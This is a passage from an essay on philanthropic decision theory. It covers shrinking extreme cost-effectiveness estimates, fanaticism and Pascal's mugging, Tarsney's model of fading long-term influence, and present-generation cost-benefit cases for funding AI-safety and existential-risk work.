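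The shape of the extreme tail is less clear. In *How Popular is Your Paper?*, an analysis of 783,339 papers published in 1981, the number of papers with *x* citations falls roughly as 1/*x*³ at the high end. Papers with at least ten times as many citations are therefore about a hundred times rarer. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014), a review, reports agreement that a lognormal fits most of the range and a power law fits the tail. But *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) found that neither fits the very top, where some papers have runaway citation counts. We would need to know the shape of the distribution there to tell which row of the last table applies.

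Citations may also exaggerate how much papers differ in value. Researchers tend to cite papers that others have cited, which can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of citations even among papers of similar merit. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) concludes from a model of this process that citation counts seem meaningless as a measure of scientific value. That goes too far, because the small differences that this process amplifies can be real differences in value. Citations could also greatly understate the inequality, if one result made advanced AI safe while thousands of well-cited papers contributed nothing.

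If we take citations at face value anyway, the ISCA figures correspond to a lognormal with a log standard deviation of about 1.5. Charity A's error has one of 3.13. The weight on an estimate is then

$$w = \frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2 + 3.13^2} \approx 0.19$$

If one group's estimate is 1,000 times as high as another's, we should expect the first group to do about 3.6 times as much good. That is a reason to prefer it, but a difference in cost or in how much a grantmaker trusts the staff could easily outweigh that reason. The calculation also treats a research group like a single paper. A group produces many papers, and the good and bad ones partly average out, which would make groups more alike than single papers are, and *w* smaller.

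### How large the errors are

An error of 3.13 doesn't look pessimistic given the actual errors we know of. Hazem's misattributed probability changed the answer by a factor of 33, and Sempere's misplaced decimal point changed his by a factor of ten. Readers can find slips like these by checking sources and redoing sums, but those checks don't reveal errors of judgement. Buhl and ALLFED differed by a factor of about 100 on resilient foods. If two analysts have independent errors of 3.13, the standard deviation of the difference between their estimates is a factor of 84, so a gap of about 100 would be unremarkable. However, one pair of estimates is weak evidence, and Buhl was answering a narrower question.

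Azevedo and colleagues describe a better method for a company that runs many tests. It can split each experiment at random into two smaller ones and see how well the first result predicts the second. Lewis proposed something similar for charities. If two teams independently estimate the same projects, the correlation between their estimates is exactly *w* (measured on logarithms if the errors multiply), so nobody has to guess the size of the errors. He suggested trying this on repeated editions of the Disease Control Priorities estimates.

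Testing whether estimates for AI safety groups correlate would take two teams and a list of perhaps thirty groups. Sempere's six researchers covered nine grants, but they had read the same briefing and most of them then discussed it. Two teams that took their figures for AI risk from the same few forecasts would also share any errors in those forecasts, and the correlation would be too high. A low correlation would be more informative, because it would show that the ranking depends on who makes it.

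On current evidence, the errors in comparing research groups are probably larger than the real differences between them, so an extreme estimate for one group mostly reflects an extreme combination of guesses.

### The reply that these groups stay ahead

Defenders of existential-risk charities can accept all of this, because an enormous estimate may still exceed every alternative after shrinkage. MIRI still ranked second of four in Oxford after the prior cut its estimate 11-million-fold. Dickens's narrowest prior reduced the estimate for AI safety from 10⁴⁰ to 225, still about 40 times the value of malaria nets. A donor who concludes that an estimate is exaggerated a hundredfold, or ten thousandfold, has not yet shown that the money should go elsewhere.

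Salamon's estimate is a good test because it counts only people now alive, so it doesn't depend on a vast future. By this estimate, AI research is 8,000 times as cost-effective as the best aid. Dividing by 109, the typical exaggeration of the best of ten, leaves 73. The shrinkage formula with *w* at 0.19 reduces the estimate further. If the typical AI research group is as cost-effective as the best aid, the posterior median for Salamon's project is 5.4 times the value of that aid. The posterior mean is higher, at about 13 times, because some uncertainty remains. So the reply succeeds on these assumptions.

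This result also depends heavily on the assumption that the typical group is as cost-effective as the best aid. If the typical group is less cost-effective, the posterior mean falls almost in proportion, and it equals the best aid when the typical group is about 1/24 as cost-effective. GiveWell starts from the assumption that a charity falls far short of its promises, and a donor who shares that view of research groups could easily choose a figure below 1/24. A donor who thinks the field has found a neglected and urgent problem might start with the typical group well above the best aid.

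Salamon's calculation does little to settle this disagreement about the field. Suppose one donor thinks the typical group is as good as aid and another thinks it is 1/24 as good. After both apply the formula to her estimate, their values for her project still differ by a factor of about 13. An estimate ten times higher would raise both values by only about 54% and leave that factor unchanged. To come closer to agreement, the donors would need evidence about what research groups of this kind usually achieve.

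## Whether to fund a small chance of an enormous benefit

Suppose the estimate for one research project is correct, and the project has a far higher expected value than malaria nets but will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor still has to decide whether to choose by expected value.

An expected value can depend on unlikely scenarios without being controversial. The best 1% of Charity A's draws account for about 79% of its mean, but people routinely insure against dangers less likely than 1%. The dispute is over much smaller chances. On the Oxford project's unadjusted inputs, giving $10,000 to MIRI has a 1 in 49 million chance of saving the future, while spending the same sum on malaria nets saves two or three lives.

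### The argument for fanaticism

The philosopher Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. The money can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of extra lives has to choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

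Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a benefit is better than a smaller benefit for certain, if the uncertain benefit is large enough. More exactly, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* such that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. For someone who maximises expected value, any *V* above *v*/ε is large enough.

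Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, proceeds by small steps:

1. Start with the certainty of saving one life.
2. Exchange it for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives, which seems clearly better.
3. Exchange that for a chance 99.9999% as large of saving vastly more lives, and keep making exchanges of this kind.
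4. After about 21 million exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.
5. If every exchange was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certainty at the start.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turned this argument into a trilemma. A *reckless* donor accepts the conclusion. A *timid* donor refuses one of the exchanges, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third donor has intransitive preferences, accepting every exchange but denying that the last gamble beats the original certainty. This donor would pay a little for each exchange, then pay again to swap the last gamble for the certainty, and end up where they started with less money.

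Wilkinson acknowledges that many people would rather refuse an exchange than accept fanaticism, but he replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are good evidence that we neglect chances we ought to take seriously. They are less informative about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because nobody has ever had to learn to handle one.

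Allowing for errors in the probability doesn't remove the problem either. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of Pascal's Mugging, in which Pascal hands over his wallet. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the rest a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger promises just enough to make the offer worth 1.5 wallets by Pascal's own estimate. If Pascal guesses that he has met the more honest kind, the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If he guesses the less honest kind, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to trust only the muggers who seem less trustworthy. Correcting for error changes how large the reward must be, but some reward is always large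 enough.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to resist the case for funding tiny chances is to treat any chance below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, the Oxford project's one chance in 49 million counts as zero. But on the same inputs, a whole research career costs $1.8 million and has one chance in 270,000, which counts in full. Under this rule, a donor who gives $10,000 wastes it unless 179 others give the same amount to fund a career together. Yudkowsky's standard, that the project as a whole should have a fair chance of working, avoids this result, but someone has to decide what counts as the whole project.

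Ignoring chances below a threshold also makes rankings change abruptly. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01 in a million chance of saving one person is better than a 0.99 in a million chance of saving everyone alive. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept an abrupt change like this somewhere, unless they let a ranking change when all the stakes are multiplied by the same number.

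The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the threshold by arguing that we live only once. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for gambles this unlikely to average out. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people. If a million donors each take an independent one-in-a-million chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

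That reply works less well for extinction, because the donors' chances aren't independent. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, or if no research could have made it safe, all one million donations fail.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to resist is to hold that extra lives add less and less value as the total grows, so that value approaches a ceiling. For example, the value of a world in which *N* people ever live might be

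$$u(N) = \frac{N}{N + 10\ \text{billion}}$$

Adding even an infinite number of lives to an empty world is then worth only 10 billion times as much as adding one life. A one in 50 billion chance of an infinite future is worth a fifth of a life, so a donor should save one person instead. The Oxford gamble is still much better than saving one person, since a one in 49 million chance of reaching the ceiling is worth about 200 lives.

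Roughly 100 billion people have already lived, and if they count towards *N*, one more life adds much less than it would in an empty world. The gap between the present total and the ceiling is now worth 110 billion times as much as one life, so the one in 50 billion chance is worth 2.2 lives and the donor should take it. The right choice therefore depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt, although no donation can affect them. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, after a similar argument in population ethics.

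A ceiling also makes a donor timid once things are going well. If 10 trillion lives were already secure, this formula would put the world at 99.9% of the ceiling, and the donor would refuse an extra 0.2% risk of losing everything, however large the possible improvement.

### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, has developed a more permissive rule, under which a donor must avoid stochastically dominated options but may otherwise depart from expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level.

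Considered alone, neither malaria nets nor the Oxford gamble dominates the other, because the nets give a better chance of saving at least two lives and the gamble gives a better chance of saving billions. But a donor who cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about everything the donation can't affect, such as how well past lives went and whether other planets have inhabitants. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominate.

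According to Wilkinson, the gamble dominates if its prize is large enough and the background uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale factor of at least *v*/ε. A Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and half of it lies within one scale factor of its centre. For two lives against one chance in 49 million, *v*/ε is 98 million lives. That is not much uncertainty about the value of everything else in the universe, though the condition also requires the tails to have the right shape.

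In a note to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) concludes that our background uncertainty is probably large enough to matter. Even someone who rejects fanaticism would then probably have to choose to reduce existential risk, if doing so has the highest expected value. He adds that other reasonable probabilities could reverse this conclusion, and calls such cases borderline.

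The drawback is that the donor's duty depends on ignorance about irrelevant events. In Wilkinson's example, a donor who is unsure how well people lived in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation may be obliged to choose the gamble. Yet the donor can know that once excavation settled the question, the gamble would no longer be better than the safe option, whatever the archaeologists found. It seems irrational to rank the gamble higher today while knowing this.

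Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is less absurd than any alternative. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the Egyptology argument against recent objections. Tarsney has moved in the same direction, arguing in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that fully rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles: "better than" never runs in a circle, a minimal version of dominance holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse.

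A donor need not find fanaticism attractive, but the examples suggest that the choice of theory matters less for AI safety than for positronium. At one chance in 49 million, the AI safety gamble beats nets under the ceiling and may well beat them under stochastic dominance. Only the threshold rules it out, and only if the donor considers the gift on its own.

### How influence on the future fades

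These arguments start from a given chance of changing the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks how quickly that chance shrinks with time. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. The obvious objection is that we can't predict those effects.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million, on help for people in poor countries and on research to prevent pandemics. The research raises the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now by a small amount *p*. That advantage lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another civilisation might have filled the gap if ours had died out. If such events occur at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that the advantage survives for *t* years after the first thousand is e^(−*rt*). The research is therefore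 worth

$$p \times \int_0^{t_f} v(t)\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

where *v*(*t*) is the yearly value of civilisation and *t*_f is the time when the universe can no longer support life.

Tarsney sets *p* at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion. He assumes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least 1 percentage point. That effort would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours. He intends the estimate of *p* as a very low minimum, since early work probably achieves more than later work.

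If humanity stays on earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the integral is almost exactly 6 billion divided by *r*. The research is then worth 0.00012/*r* years of healthy life. The later version of the paper gives a figure of 10,000 years of healthy life per $1 million for public health programmes. The research beats that only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or less than one nullifying event every 83 million years on average. An earthbound civilisation would probably face such events more often than that.

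The result is very different if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. Value then grows with the cube of time, and the research has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper. The table converts results from the 2020 draft, which used a lower benchmark, to the later benchmark of 10,000 years.

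| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average time until one occurs | Value of the research relative to public health |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | about a millionth |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.0003 |
| 0.0135% | 7,400 years | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 47 million |

Cutting the rate from 0.01% to 0.001% multiplies the value by 10,000. The model applies a constant rate only after the first thousand years, so it allows for a "time of perils" before then. Tarsney thinks 0.0135% is towards the high end of what is plausible. The research is therefore probably the better option if people settle space, but not if they remain on earth.

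The floor for *p* matters as much as the rate. Another estimate that Tarsney cites implies a *p* of about 10⁻⁷, five million times higher than the floor. With that figure, the research beats public health even if civilisation never leaves Earth, as long as *r* is below 6% a year.

A donor who is unsure about all this would average over the possibilities, and most of the average comes from remote ones. In Thornley's example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space. If they do, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is no more than one in a million a year, and a 1 in a million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ lives by powering computers that run minds. On these assumptions, the research is worth over 100 billion times as much as public health.

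If the last two possibilities are independent, this scenario has a probability of 1 in 10¹². Even then, the $1 million has only a 2 in 10¹⁴ chance of saving such a future, so the overall chance is 2 in 10²⁶. Without the crowded stars, the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as public health, but that value depends on a chance of about 2 in 10²⁰. One reviewer of the published paper suggested that the probability of the crowded stars could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant, but Tarsney thought that overconfident.

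He concludes that longtermism survives the objection for anyone committed to maximising expected value, but that the result is unclear for anyone wary of acting on such tiny probabilities.

### When no ranking is possible

Tarsney assumes that a donor can give each possibility a precise probability. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that our evidence about long-run effects is often too poor to justify precise probabilities, and that we should then use a set of reasonable probability distributions instead of choosing one.

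Donors with such a set need a new decision rule. Mogensen considers the "maximality" rule, under which a donor may choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected value on *every* distribution in the set. When choosing between two options, a donor may pick either if each has the higher expected value on at least one distribution.

He applies the rule to the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 per wish. All else equal, saving a child's life is obviously better than granting a wish. But saving lives may increase the population or, if parents respond by having fewer children, reduce it. Either change could affect the environment, the pace of invention and, very slightly, the risk of extinction.

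Even a slight effect on extinction risk can leave the donor with no reason to prefer bed nets to granting a wish. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. On one reasonable probability distribution, saving a child lowers the risk of extinction by 2 in 10¹⁶, and on another it raises the risk by the same amount. Counting the child's own life, saving the child is then worth three lives on the first distribution and minus one on the second. Granting a wish, if it has no such effects, is worth almost nothing on either, so it is worse than saving the child on the first distribution and better on the second.

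Unknown side effects are less likely to swamp the benefit of work aimed directly at preventing extinction. The Oxford estimate for $10,000 is about 2 in 10⁸, a hundred million times the accidental effect in the example. But the work may raise the risk it is meant to reduce, as Dickens believes much past safety research did. If even one reasonable distribution gives this harm more weight than the benefit, the rule leaves AI safety unranked too. Mogensen expects that donors will not be obliged to fund such projects, because there is so little evidence that they work.

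The maximality rule has its own problems. Suppose someone offers a donor two bets in a row on an event whose probability is very unclear. The first bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second reverses the payments. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but the rule allows the donor to refuse each in turn and so forgo it.

Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out the rule, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives serious weight to the long term and doesn't understate our uncertainty.

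### Counting only people now alive

Most of these problems shrink if a donor considers only the present generation. A change of 2 in 10¹⁶ in the risk of extinction, multiplied by 8 billion people, is less than two millionths of a life, which is too small to matter when comparing nets with wishes. The benefit is also capped at 8 billion lives, so *V* cannot keep growing to justify ever-smaller chances.

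The case for reducing the risk can still hold under this restriction, as Jones's calculation illustrates. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. The $10 million is the value of a "statistical life", which adds up what people would pay for many small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

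Jones's figure of about 5% of national income comes from spreading $100,000 a person over two decades, which is $5,000 a person each year. For a population of 340 million, that is around $1.7 trillion a year.

This is the most that it would be worth paying to remove the whole 1%. If the money removes only part of the risk, the limit is lower in proportion:

| Share of a 1% risk removed | Worth to each American | Worth per year to the United States, over 20 years |
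|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| A tenth | $10,000 | $170 billion |
| A hundredth | $1,000 | $17 billion |
| A thousandth | $100 | $1.7 billion |

Spending $1 billion a year for twenty years, roughly Coefficient Giving's current rate, would be worthwhile counting only the benefits to Americans if it eliminated about 1/1,700 of a 1% risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured whether the spending would reduce the risk that much, but the claim doesn't depend on a vast future or a belief that catastrophe is likely.

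Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument about governments. They hold that the cost-benefit analysis officials already use for other safety measures justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, so governments and voters can support this spending without accepting longtermism. A $400 billion programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. That is about $1.2 million per life, well below the $10 million that policymakers are willing to pay to save a life.

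### From the cause to the organisation

A programme that passes a government's test may still not be worth a donor's money. A donor can save a life with malaria nets for about $4,000, which is 2,500 times less than the government's limit of $10 million. If we count everyone in the world and not just Americans, the imaginary programme saves lives at $50,000 each, about 12 times the cost of nets. Although it would be an excellent use of taxes, a donor who cares only about people now alive would do much better to buy nets.

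To match nets on this basis, $10 million has to lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in 3.2 million. Salamon's estimate implies a far larger reduction, and Rethink Priorities' default inputs for its AI megaproject imply a smaller one. A donor who demands a reasonable chance of personally making a difference may refuse even a project that meets this threshold. Yudkowsky's standard, though, is whether the effort as a whole has a fair chance of success.

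A donor also can't use the present-generation argument to choose between AI safety groups, because the price of a statistical life, like the probability of catastrophe, cancels out when two groups are compared. The donor still has to judge what each group's work achieves.

The argument also doesn't remove the heavy tail from the estimate for a single group. If we fix the value at stake for charity A at 8 billion lives and leave the other four factors as uncertain as before, the log standard deviation falls only from 3.13 to 2.80. The ratio of the mean to the median falls from 134 to about 50, and the top 1% of draws still account for about 68% of the mean.

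A government can fund many groups at once and care only about the total benefit. Suppose it funds ten equally and one of them produces all the benefit. A donor who can't tell them apart and picks one at random achieves as much per dollar on average as the government, but has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. So if the average group is good enough, the case for the cause is a reason to give to some group, or to a fund that supports several, but not a reason to prefer the group with the highest estimate.
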